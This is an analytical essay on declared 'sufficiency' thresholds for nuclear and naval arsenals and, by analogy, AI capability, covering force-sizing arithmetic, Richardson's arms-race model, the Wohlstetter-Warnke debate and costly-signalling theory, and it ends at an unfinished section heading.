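# Declared Sufficiency Thresholds for Arms and AI Capability, and Whether They Hold After a Rival Gains

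## What is a declared sufficiency threshold, and when does it bind?

A sufficiency threshold is a level of arms, computing power or AI capability that its owner publicly calls adequate for its purpose. The owner is usually a state, although AI companies have published similar limits in recent years. Admiralties stated such levels in battleships before the First World War, and nuclear-armed states have stated them in warheads or in the damage a force must be able to do. Owners generally declare a threshold with a rival in mind. A "rival's gain" is any increase in that rival's capability after the declaration, whether from more weapons, better accuracy, new defences or a more capable AI model.

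Calling a level "enough" is different from promising to stop there. A government that calls 200 warheads enough is giving its opinion of what it needs, and it can build 300 without breaking its word unless it has also said it will stop at 200. A ceiling is a level the owner says it will not exceed, and a floor is a level it says it must reach. People often confuse the two. If an admiralty tells parliament that it needs sixteen battleships, the treasury may treat sixteen as the most it will pay for, but the admiralty has not promised to stop at sixteen.

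Neither kind of level means much until the owner says what the force is for. Preble and Ruiz, in *In a Nuclear World, Arms Control Is the Only True Deterrent*, prefer to ask "enough for what?" They argue that nobody can work out a sufficient number in the abstract, because an arsenal too large for one job may be too small for another.

### Deterrence, warheads and compute

Most nuclear-armed states use their arsenals for deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to attack because the costs would outweigh the gains. They usually threaten retaliation, so deterrence depends on the weapons that would still work after the adversary had struck first. Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, showed how much this condition matters in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. A commentator had supposed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete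 bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even a dispersed and heavily sheltered bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

Some states have concluded that the remaining part can be small. This policy is called minimum deterrence, a term that Giles, Cleary and Ledgerwood (2003) consider imprecise in *Minimum Nuclear Deterrence Research*, a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. It usually means being able to do enough damage in retaliation to deter an aggressor, but far less than would annihilate a society.

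A declared number of warheads can refer to a state's stockpile, which is every warhead its military holds, or only to its deployed warheads, which are those already on missiles or at bomber bases. A government that caps only deployed warheads can keep others in storage and load them onto missiles later. Missile defence also affects how to read a declared number, because a rival that builds interceptors to destroy incoming warheads can weaken a retaliatory force without adding any offensive weapons.

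In AI, the corresponding quantities are model capability and compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Frontier models are the most capable at a given time, so any limit a developer sets relative to the frontier moves whenever a competitor advances. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capability advances so that safety work can keep up.

### Four forms of threshold

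The simplest form is the fixed-number threshold, such as Britain's 2010 promise to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads.

A ratio threshold sets the owner's level relative to a rival's. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, told the House of Commons that Britain had been building towards a 60 per cent superiority over Germany in "Dreadnoughts", the modern battleships of the period (Hansard, *Navy Estimates 1912-13*).

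A task threshold specifies something the force must be able to do. Under the assured destruction criterion of the 1960s, the United States sized its nuclear forces by the damage they could do after absorbing a first strike. AI developers can similarly define limits by what a model can do. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.

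A conditional threshold is a promise to stop or slow at a stated point, but only if rivals meet a stated condition. Churchill's speech also contains one. He expected Germany to lay down three large warships in 1913 and Britain to answer with five. If Germany built none that year, he said, Britain would build none either, provided no other navy did anything dangerous in the meantime.

### How a rival's gain changes the number

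A task threshold does not contain a number, but planners can derive one. Let T be the number of weapons that must arrive on their targets. Let s be the share of the force that survives the enemy's attack, r the share of the survivors that work properly, and p the share of those that penetrate the enemy's defences. Out of N weapons, N × s × r × p will arrive. Setting that product equal to T and solving for N gives the size of force required:

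N = T / (s × r × p)

Suppose that 100 warheads must arrive, half the force would survive, 80 per cent of the survivors would work, and the rival has no defences. Then the owner needs N = 100 / (0.5 × 0.8 × 1) = 250 warheads. If the rival makes its missiles accurate enough to cut survival from 0.5 to 0.4, the requirement rises to 312.5, which rounds up to 313. The owner needs 63 more warheads, even though its doctrine and targets have not changed.

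| Situation | s | r | p | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 250 |
| Rival's missiles become more accurate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 313 |
| Rival's defences stop one warhead in five | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 313 |
| Rival adds weapons that threaten neither survival nor penetration | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 250 |
| A more vulnerable force | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 625 |
| The same vulnerable force after its rival's accuracy improves | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1,250 |

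Because s is in the denominator, the same loss of survivability raises the requirement far more for a vulnerable force. A fall of ten percentage points in s adds 63 warheads when half the force would have survived, and 625 when only a fifth would have. States with small, exposed arsenals therefore have the most reason to react to a rival's accuracy.

Published estimates use similar arithmetic. Oelrich (2001), in *Sizing Post-Cold War Nuclear Forces*, asked what it would take to wreck Russia's economy in retaliation. Fewer than 500 plants generated nearly all of the country's electricity, and Oelrich judged that destroying 80 per cent of that capacity might well be enough. If weapons are 80 per cent reliable, 500 warheads, one for each plant, would achieve this. In the formula, T is 400 and r is 0.8. Oelrich counted only warheads that had survived an attack and left missile defence aside,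 so a state that expected to lose half its force would have to start with 1,000.

The inputs are much less certain than the division. *India's Nuclear Force Structure 2025* (Kanwal, 2016) reports that the Indian physicist R. R. Subramanian wanted at least 425 warheads because he assumed that only 30 per cent would destroy their targets. That leaves 125 to 130 effective weapons, about 100 for China and the rest for Pakistan. Kanwal thinks 30 per cent is very pessimistic but sees no firm basis for a higher figure. At 60 per cent, the same target list would need about 213 warheads, so half of the proposed arsenal depends on a guess about performance.

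The formula leaves out some requirements. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force, and one was deciding to retaliate and communicating that decision. If an attack kills the leadership or cuts its links to the missile crews, a larger N does not help.

### Does the rival's arsenal matter?

Most claims that a state can stop building while its rival continues are based on the case in the fourth row of the table, where the rival builds and the requirement stays at 250. In *India's Nuclear Force Structure*, Kanwal (2000) states the general principle that the force needed for retaliation depends on the damage to be done, not on the size of the adversary's arsenal, as long as enough weapons survive a first strike.

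A rival's extra weapons leave the owner's requirement unchanged only if they cannot reach the owner's forces, or if those forces are hidden well enough that numbers make no difference. Pran Pahwa, a retired Indian general whose work Kanwal also surveys, proposed 182 warheads for India and assumed that China would fire two warheads at each of them. China would then need 364 to attack the whole force. A rival with 250 warheads could not cover every target, but one that grew to 400 could, even without better accuracy.

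There is evidence that such changes are more than hypothetical. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) judged that the growing accuracy of China's shorter-range systems could threaten the survival of India's deterrent, though it rated nuclear stability between the two countries as relatively high. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) thought similar pressure from American capabilities might require China either to enlarge its force to keep its strategy workable or to abandon that strategy.

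The number of weapons that counts as sufficient also depends on the task. Oelrich contrasts retaliation with damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. For damage limitation, the number required depends directly on how many weapons the enemy has and how it bases them, so every gain by the rival adds to the target list. To avoid this, Preble and Ruiz would size the American force to inflict appreciable harm on the ten largest population centres of each nuclear-armed state, a list that does not lengthen when an adversary hardens or diversifies its arsenal. Amato (2026), in *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START*, wants the United States to be able to strike the nuclear forces of either Russia or China and still credibly deter the other, and concludes that this requires roughly 2,400 deployed warheads. (Amato's publisher,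 the Atlantic Council, discloses that a manufacturer of nuclear bombers sponsors its work on strategic forces.) Most of the difference between Amato's position and that of Preble and Ruiz comes from the task rather than the arithmetic.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows what T has to be. In a paper published by Brookings (2012), the strategist Keith Payne criticised the "unwarranted confidence" that Cold War planners placed in counting survivable weapons against a list of targets. China's record gives this objection some support. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984 and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate far from assured in each. Wu infers that China's criterion for effective deterrence is very low. If a government is satisfied with a fair chance that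 a few warheads will arrive, s can fall a long way before that government feels obliged to build more. The formula is best read as the requirement that follows from a stated task, and it cannot predict what a given government will do.

Applying a ratio threshold requires none of this analysis. Under a standard of 60 per cent superiority, the owner needs 16 ships if a rival has 10. If the rival adds five, the owner must add eight to reach 24, whether or not the new ships endanger anything the owner cares about. Two rivals cannot both meet such a standard against each other.

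A threshold set as a fixed number does not change when a rival gains. The gain creates a gap between the declared level and what the owner now believes it needs, and the owner has to accept the gap or change the number.

### Telling restraint from slack

After a rival's gain, a threshold can hold, or its owner can redefine or drop it. It holds if the owner keeps the same level, counts it the same way, and acts accordingly. The owner redefines it by still claiming sufficiency but changing the number, unit, comparison or task. Switching a warhead cap from the whole stockpile to deployed weapons is a redefinition even if the figure stays the same. The owner drops it by withdrawing the declaration or ceasing to observe it. A task threshold can therefore hold while the arsenal grows, as it does when the requirement in the example rises from 250 to 313.

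A threshold that holds is therefore weak evidence of restraint. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, make this point about treaties with a story about a school board member who favours spending cuts. She finds that orchestras in her district, which now rehearse far less, make about as few mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that has kept up its support for music. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her district's orchestras switched to easier music. States likewise tend to sign agreements they can easily keep. Downs and colleagues therefore measure an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

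By the same measure, a declared threshold binds if its owner builds less than it would have built without the declaration. It has slack if the owner stays within it only because it wants no more. If a state needs 250 warheads and declares a ceiling of 280, the ceiling has 30 warheads of slack. If a rival's improved accuracy then raises the requirement to 313, the ceiling begins to bind, and a state that stays at 280 gives up 33 warheads it would otherwise want. A rival's gain is therefore useful to historians, because it can give the owner a reason to break a ceiling it previously had no reason to break. Floors bind in this sense only if a treasury or legislature uses them as caps. More often, they are used to argue for building.

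It is hard to tell whether a threshold binds, because no one can observe what the owner would have built without it. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from either the level of arms at signing or a projection of the earlier yearly trend, and admit that both are crude. The first estimate suggests that the 1972 US-Soviet interim agreement on strategic arms did little to constrain the United States, since it froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the country had none under construction. Their method works poorly for the deep cuts agreed around the end of the Cold War. Those cuts look large against any earlier trend, but the Soviet system that had produced the trend was disappearing.

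A lack of money can also look like restraint. Giles and colleagues found that Britain, France and China could not have put more into nuclear weapons without sharply damaging their conventional forces or their economies, and that each "made a virtue of its limitations". Low numbers in such cases are weak evidence that the declaration limited anything. The evidence is better when a government or company had the money and capacity to go further, its officials or engineers pressed it to do so, and it cancelled a ship or held back a model because of a limit it had announced.

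## Do states build because their rivals build?

A rival's gain tests a state's declared ceiling only if it gives that state a reason to build more. Many accounts of arms races assume that it does, describing an action-reaction process in which each state arms because the other has armed. Critics reply that states arm mostly for reasons other than their rivals' weapons. If the critics are right, a state may keep to its declared level while a rival grows simply because the rival's growth never mattered to its planners.

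### Richardson's equations

The best-known version of the action-reaction account comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model has two countries, A and B, with arms levels x and y. It describes how fast each level changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

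Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains the three terms. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, and k measures the strength of that reaction. The term −ax is "fatigue", the degree to which A's existing arms slow its further building. The constant g is "grievance", which leads A to arm even if B has no arms. The corresponding symbols for B are l, b and h.

Neither level changes once x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b. Whether the two countries reach that point depends on how strongly they react to each other. Suppose B adds one weapon. A eventually adds k/a weapons in reply, and B answers each of those with l/b more, so B adds kl/(ab) weapons after one full round. If kl < ab, each round is smaller than the last and the two countries settle. If kl > ab, each round is larger and both arsenals grow without limit.

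Some thresholds can be written in these terms. A standard of 60 per cent superiority, like the one Churchill described for the Royal Navy, means k/a = 1.6 with no grievance. If both sides adopted it, kl/ab would be 2.56 and neither could ever stop building. A government that sets its requirement without regard to the rival's arsenal has a k of zero.

With k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, both countries' arms levels settle at 10. B's grievance (h) then rises to 25, perhaps because a more ambitious government takes office. In the last two rows of the table, B ignores A's arms (l = 0), but it starts at the same arms level and its grievance rises by the same amount (h goes from 20 to 35).

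| Case | A's level | B's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B's grievance rises and A reacts freely | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| B's grievance rises and A keeps a ceiling of 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| B ignores A's arms and A reacts freely | 13.75 | 17.5 | 3.75 |
| B ignores A's arms and A keeps a ceiling of 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

A lowers B's total from 20 to 17.5 by keeping its ceiling, because B no longer has A's extra weapons to respond to. The gap still widens from 5 to 7.5. Most of B's increase came from its own grievance, which A's restraint does not reduce. If B ignores A's arms, A's ceiling does not change B's total and only widens the gap.

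Restraint by one side matters more when reactions are strong. With k = l = 3 and the other values unchanged, kl exceeds ab and the race has no resting point. If A stays at 10, B stops at 27.5. This ends a race that would otherwise continue indefinitely, but leaves A with little more than a third of B's arms. Whether A can accept that depends on whether B's weapons threaten A's ability to retaliate, which the equations do not include.

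Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. He took the exponential growth in spending as support for the model, although he noted that other conflicts had not followed arms races. He wrote that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not claim that governments were bound to follow them.

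Smith mainly objects that the model is too vague to test without further assumptions. The fatigue term could represent economic exhaustion, the speed at which a government moves towards the level it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation would therefore look the same whether a country that has stopped at its declared ceiling is satisfied, exhausted or slow.

### McNamara's action-reaction speech

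In a speech to newspaper editors and publishers on 18 September 1967, US defense secretary Robert McNamara gave the most influential political statement of the idea that states build arms because their rivals do. He said that nuclear build-ups on either side, and even "realistically potential actions", would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Action, Reaction*, Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

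McNamara's example was missile defence. According to the summary in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he argued that a heavy American system would push the Soviet Union to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. In the force-size formula, such a system would lower p for Soviet warheads.

Caution can lead a state to build more than its rival's forces warrant. In the same speech, published as *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that planners had to assume a "worst plausible case" about an aggressor's capabilities and intentions. If both sides do so, each prepares for a larger force than it will actually face. McNamara had gone further in private in December 1962, when he advised President Kennedy to buy twice the stated requirement for strategic forces.

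McNamara gave a second explanation in the same speech, a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. Once a weapon works well, he said, people in many quarters press the government to buy more of it than is prudent. This pressure can arise even if a rival does nothing. After explaining why a heavy missile defence would be self-defeating, McNamara ended the speech by announcing a lighter one, directed at China.

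Some American analysts thought the choice of targets could break the cycle. In 1957 a navy study group estimated that destroying Soviet cities would take no more than 1,000 megatons, equivalent to a billion tons of TNT, while attacking Soviet nuclear forces would take at least 10,000. In a 1960 follow-up, the group warned that aiming at enemy forces would tie American requirements to Soviet ones and produce an unstable race. In Richardson's terms, its members hoped to bring k close to zero by choosing a task that did not grow with the enemy's arsenal.

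### Did the United States overestimate and overreact?

Albert Wohlstetter attacked the whole account in two articles. The first, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), disputed the belief that American officials habitually exaggerated future Soviet forces and then built weapons to counter those exaggerated forces. Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts that defense secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the dates they covered.

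| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Average middle forecast, as share of actual number | Average high forecast, as share of actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 11 | 67% | 80% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 84% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 98% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 87% |

The middle of the forecast range exceeded the real number in only two of 51 cases, and the top exceeded it in only nine. The errors look worse when the comparison excludes missiles that American intelligence could already see under construction. New Soviet deployments then averaged three times the middle forecast for land-based missiles and twice the middle forecast for submarine-launched missiles.

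Wohlstetter also questioned the logic of the theory that states build in reaction to their rivals. A government that expects a large threat may decide that answering it would cost too much, which is why McNamara had rejected a heavy missile defence. A government may also build because it expects its rival to do nothing. Wohlstetter thought that if "reaction" covered cuts and inaction as well as increases, the theory became true by definition.

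The second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter 1974), examines American spending. In constant 1974 dollars, the budget for strategic forces fell from peaks above $19 billion in 1956–61 to $6.77 billion in 1974. It fell by an average of about 8 per cent a year after 1961, while Soviet strategic spending rose fairly steadily. By 1972, the total explosive power of the American stockpile was back to roughly its 1955 level. The number of offensive warheads grew by about half from 1958–60 to 1972, but their average yield fell by more than three-quarters.

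Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms control negotiator, wrote a well-known reply to Wohlstetter, and the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* credits their exchange with influencing policy for decades. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone made the most damaging replies to the forecasts, in comments printed with Wohlstetter's second article. They called the claim of "invariable" overestimation a straw man and said Wohlstetter had chosen his data selectively. American officials had underestimated the number of Soviet missiles, but they had overestimated how soon those missiles would become accurate or carry several independently aimed warheads. They had also expected too much of Soviet missile defence and of China's long-range missiles. Halperin and Stone argued that these overestimates had justified American programmes.

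Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, gave the best example in the same issue. He recalled that at one point in the early 1960s the United States expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors and another 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and none clearly identifiable as short-range. The United States had put multiple warheads on its newer missiles partly to be sure of penetrating the defences it expected. Nitze added that Soviet planners then gave up on defences that the new warheads would have defeated.

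Falling American budgets are strong evidence against an endless spiral, but weaker evidence against the idea that the two states reacted to each other. In the stable version of the worked example, if A starts at 20 and B at 5, with both grievances at 10, A will cut while B builds. Each is reacting to the other, but A has more than it wants and B has less. The United States had built first, so Soviet growth in the 1960s could have been partly a delayed response. That explanation is less convincing for the years after Soviet missile numbers had passed American ones and kept rising.

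### The National Institute's case studies

The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, returned to the argument nearly fifty years later. In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) interviewed former officials and examined turning points in American policy since the late 1960s, including the decision to forgo missile defences, the nuclear build-up of the 1980s and the end of the treaty limiting missile defence. The institute presented the work as an update of Wohlstetter's (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021).

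Trachtenberg and colleagues found no evidence for the claim that the United States led the race and that its restraint would have brought restraint in return. They reject that claim but do not deny that the two sides influenced each other. Many of their interviewees cited Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

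If Brown was right, the Soviet Union resembled country B in the last two rows of the first table, and an American ceiling would only have widened the gap. But his remark depends on an unstated guess about what would have happened otherwise. Soviet leaders might have built still more if the United States had not cut. The interviews cannot settle this either, because many of the interviewees had helped run the policies in question and had little reason to describe them as provocations.

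Two of the earlier works that Trachtenberg and colleagues cite report more mixed findings. An official Pentagon history of the competition up to 1972 found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and no general rule. A 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment concluded that Soviet planners did respond to American technical advances, but that the number of weapons they built depended more on the defence industry's need for steady production. A declared American limit on numbers would have had little effect on that need.

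### Services, industry and budgets

The Soviet factories are one example of how domestic interests can drive arms building. Armed services want their own weapons, manufacturers want orders, and legislators want jobs in their districts. Smith cites the German scholar Dieter Senghaas, who considered the action-reaction account highly dubious and attributed arms races to each country's own armaments policy. The American congressman Les Aspin made a similar argument in 1974, saying that the Pentagon's real competition was between the army and the navy, and never with the Soviet Union.

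Domestic politics can also hold arsenals down. Joseph Alsop, the columnist who coined the phrase "missile gap", gave an example in his comment on Wohlstetter. American intelligence had estimated in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union could have about 150 intercontinental missiles by 1961, but the Soviets built far fewer. Alsop believed that Nikita Khrushchev had capped the defence budget and that the older Soviet services had united against the expensive new missile force. He offered no documents to support this, but the episode at least shows that a state may build fewer weapons than its rival fears it can.

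Wohlstetter thought the domestic theory explained a spiral no better than the international one did. Other departments compete for the same money, and some officials have the job of cutting budgets. A working technology is also not always deployed. The United States spent ten years on a nuclear-powered aircraft and nine on the XB-70 bomber before cancelling them.

Defence budgets still reflect both foreign threats and domestic pressures. *Defense Budgets in an Uncertain Security Environment*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes much of the recent growth in defence spending to heightened threats, including the one-time $156 billion that Congress added in the summer of 2025. CSIS nevertheless judges that spending levels owe as much to politics and economics as to strategic demands. Fiscal limits can therefore keep a country below its declared ceiling after a rival gains,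 and pressure from an influential shipyard or missile plant can lead it to exceed that ceiling even when no rival has gained.

### What statistical tests find

Economists have tried to measure reaction by testing whether one country's military spending rises after its rival's does. Smith reports that most reviews of this work find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. The best case was long India and Pakistan, whose military spending between 1962 and 1997 fitted an action-reaction pattern fairly well. That relationship seems to have broken down after 1997, about the time both countries openly became nuclear powers.

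Larger samples also give mixed results. In *Determining Military Expenditures*, Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009) studied military spending as a share of the economy in 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. Their main method, fixed effects, compares each country with itself in other years, so that permanent differences between countries do not distort the result. Rivals' spending had a small positive effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Spending by a wider "security web", mostly neighbours and regional powers whether hostile or not, had a clear positive effect.

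This finding fits poorly with the action-reaction account, which implies that hostile countries should matter most. Dunne and colleagues suggest that governments may be keeping up with their neighbours' latest equipment regardless of threat. They also found no consistent pattern when they divided the sample by income.

In *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) measured the danger countries faced rather than relying only on rivals' arms. Using data on 165 countries from 1950 to 2000, they estimated the probability that each would enter a fatal military dispute, then tested whether this probability helped to explain military spending. A rise of one percentage point in the probability was associated with about 3 per cent more spending. Governments therefore seem to respond to danger, but a rival can become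 more dangerous without adding weapons.

Binyam Solomon, a Canadian defence scientist, studied middle powers using data covering a longer period and a method that estimates short-run and long-run effects separately. These countries also reacted to measures of threat. But their military spending rose proportionally faster than national income, which Solomon interprets as a sign that they value military power partly for status. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) estimates how thirteen NATO allies responded to sudden increases in US military spending since 1970, but leaves the response of adversaries, the central question here, to future work.

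It is hard to tell whether states are reacting to each other, partly because a shared cause can produce the same figures. Suppose that neither country in Richardson's model responds to the other (k = l = 0), that a = b = 2, and that a crisis elsewhere raises both grievances from 20 to 30. Each country's arms total then rises from 10 to 15. An economist who saw only the totals might conclude that each country was responding to the other. Steady exponential growth does not settle the question either, since two defence industries expanding independently would also produce it.

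Other problems can hide a real reaction. A country's spending last year usually predicts its spending this year very well, which leaves little for the rival's spending to explain. Results also change with the exchange rate used to compare the two budgets. Budget totals also don't show what the money buys. A government can answer a rival's interceptors by refitting existing missiles, with little change in its overall budget.

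Reactions to what a rival is expected to build are even harder to detect. Comparing American warheads with deployed Soviet defences in the early 1970s would show a large increase in warheads and almost no defences, and would miss the reaction that Nitze described. Finding it requires records of what officials expected and why they chose a particular weapon. For declared thresholds, those records are usually better evidence than spending data, because they can show whether officials considered a rival's gain at all when making the decision.

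## What does declaring "enough" signal to a rival?

Nitze's account of Soviet interceptors suggests that states react to the forces they expect a rival to build as well as those it already has. A government that announces how much is enough may hope to change that expectation, but governments can use much the same wording for different reasons, so its rival can interpret the announcement in several ways. The government may have limited aims, or be confident that its weapons would survive an attack. It may be stating a reaction rule, as Churchill did in 1912 when he made British building depend on German building. Or it may have run short of money or resolve and be presenting that as policy.

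### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was an anti-British weapon, but argued that the British often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to German trade and colonies.

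The dilemma is worse when leaders do not realise that their own arms look threatening, because they then take a rival's response as proof of aggression. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

A state with limited aims has good reason to say so. If its rival believes it, both can stop preparing for an attack that neither intends. But an expansionist state has good reason to say the same thing, because a rival that relaxes is easier to defeat. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. Preble and Ruiz similarly argue about nuclear threats that an adversary risks little by ignoring a stated conviction, but cannot safely ignore a force whose only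 plausible use is retaliation.

Governments compare what a rival says with what it builds. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler's arms programme was defensive. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more weapons for. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States refused to let Japan have 70 per cent as many heavy cruisers as the American navy and insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman said the larger American margin kept an attack on Japan possible, so the Japanese public would think the United States wanted to be able to attack.

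Such inferences can be wrong, and Jervis thought errors especially likely because states underestimate how much they threaten others. Buying defensive weapons does not prove peaceful intent, because an aggressor may want to protect one frontier while it attacks across another. Hitler, for example, built a line of forts. Even a rival that judges today's leaders correctly has to consider their successors, because a declaration cannot bind them.

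### What a ceiling costs to announce, check and break

A declaration is more informative if it is a costly signal, meaning one that would hurt a sender who did not mean it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send such a signal. They can sink costs by taking on a burden at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they do not do as they said. Fearon's main example of tying hands is audience costs, the domestic political penalty for failing to follow through. *Introduction: Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

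In Fearon's model, leaders can signal by accepting a loss up front or by tying their hands, which makes backing down later more damaging to them. They never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Slantchev adds that military actions usually combine the two. Destroying a missile submarine, for instance, gives up something valuable immediately and makes the decision slow and expensive to reverse.

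Most declared ceilings signal much less than that. An owner whose ceiling leaves room to grow gives up nothing when declaring it. The ceiling becomes a burden only if the owner later wants more than it allows and somebody notices and objects.

| Type of ceiling | Cost of announcing it | Can a rival check it? | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "minimum" force with no number | None | No | Almost none |
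| A number above the current force | None at first | Only with its own intelligence | Criticism, if anyone finds out |
| The same number written into law | A legislative fight | Only with its own intelligence | A public vote, or the risk of exposure |
| A number below the current force, with inspectors watching the owner destroy the surplus | The value of the lost weapons | Largely | The money and years needed to rebuild |

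The penalty for breaking a declared limit depends heavily on whether others can detect the breach. Everyone can see when a president threatens war and then doesn't fight, but a government can exceed a warhead ceiling without any visible sign. It can also stop publishing the number of warheads it holds, as Britain and France have done. Inspection helps, but Jervis noted that even a perfect system reveals only what a state has now and cannot guarantee what it will want later.

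Some evidence suggests that words can matter without expensive hardware behind them. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* compares formal alliances with nuclear-armed states, a form of hand-tying, with the stationing of nuclear weapons on an ally's territory, which sinks costs. In data covering 1950 to 2000, the alliances appeared to deter attacks, and the stationed weapons appeared to add nothing. This result is encouraging for public promises in general. However, nuclear states may have stationed weapons mainly where the danger was greatest, which would hide some of the weapons' effect. A unilateral ceiling, unlike an alliance, also usually has no partner government that will complain if the promise is broken.

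### How much restraint is enough to reassure?

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, shows that two trustworthy states can use costly signals to overcome mistrust if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. Kydd applied this result to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out Kydd's model as a game with two rounds. Each player is either benign or hostile, knows only its own type, and believes that the other is benign with probability t. In each round, both choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 0, and a player who cooperates while the other defects loses 1. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting while the other cooperates. For a hostile player, these two payoffs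 are reversed. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by α, which represents the stakes in that round.

A hostile player who cooperates in the first round, in order to look benign, does worse by exactly α than if it had defected. In return it can exploit a benign partner in the second round, which is worth 2t on average. It will therefore fake restraint if α is less than 2t. A benign player gains α by cooperating with another benign player and loses α by cooperating with a hostile one. When t is below one half, this is an expected loss of α(1 − 2t). If both players turn out to be benign, they then earn 2 each by cooperating in the second round, which is again worth 2t on average. First-round cooperation is thus a reliable sign of good intentions when

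2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

| Probability that the rival is benign (t) | Smallest α that hostile players will not fake | Largest α that benign players will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd concluded that suitable stakes always exist, however little the two sides trust each other. The table supports this, but the range becomes very narrow at low levels of trust, and real governments cannot measure stakes precisely enough to hit it. At t = 0.1, a stake below 0.20 is too small to prove much and one above 0.25 is too dangerous to try.

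A state choosing a ceiling should therefore set it low enough to rule out something an aggressor would want, but high enough that the state could survive a rival's cheating. A ceiling well above what even an aggressor would plausibly plan to build rules out nothing useful to it, while a deep cut in an already vulnerable force may leave the state unable to survive cheating. Rivals that deeply distrust each other would do better to start with a small restriction, such as a freeze on one type of missile, and attempt larger ones if it holds.

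Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates at Purdue University, who played the game repeatedly for small sums of money. They set t at one third, one half or two thirds and varied α from 0.2 to 2. Benign players accounted for less than 60 per cent of first-round cooperation when α was 0.2 and nearly 85 per cent when it was 2. Other players also became more trusting after seeing cooperation at higher stakes. As Kydd's model predicts, pairs of benign players reached mutual cooperation most often at intermediate stakes.

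They still failed much more often than the model predicts. When t was one third, benign pairs ended up in needless conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even with α between 0.4 and 1. Students playing for a dollar are a poor proxy for defence ministers, but the conditions were unusually favourable because every player knew the payoffs, the odds and exactly what the other player had done.

### Round numbers and other focal points

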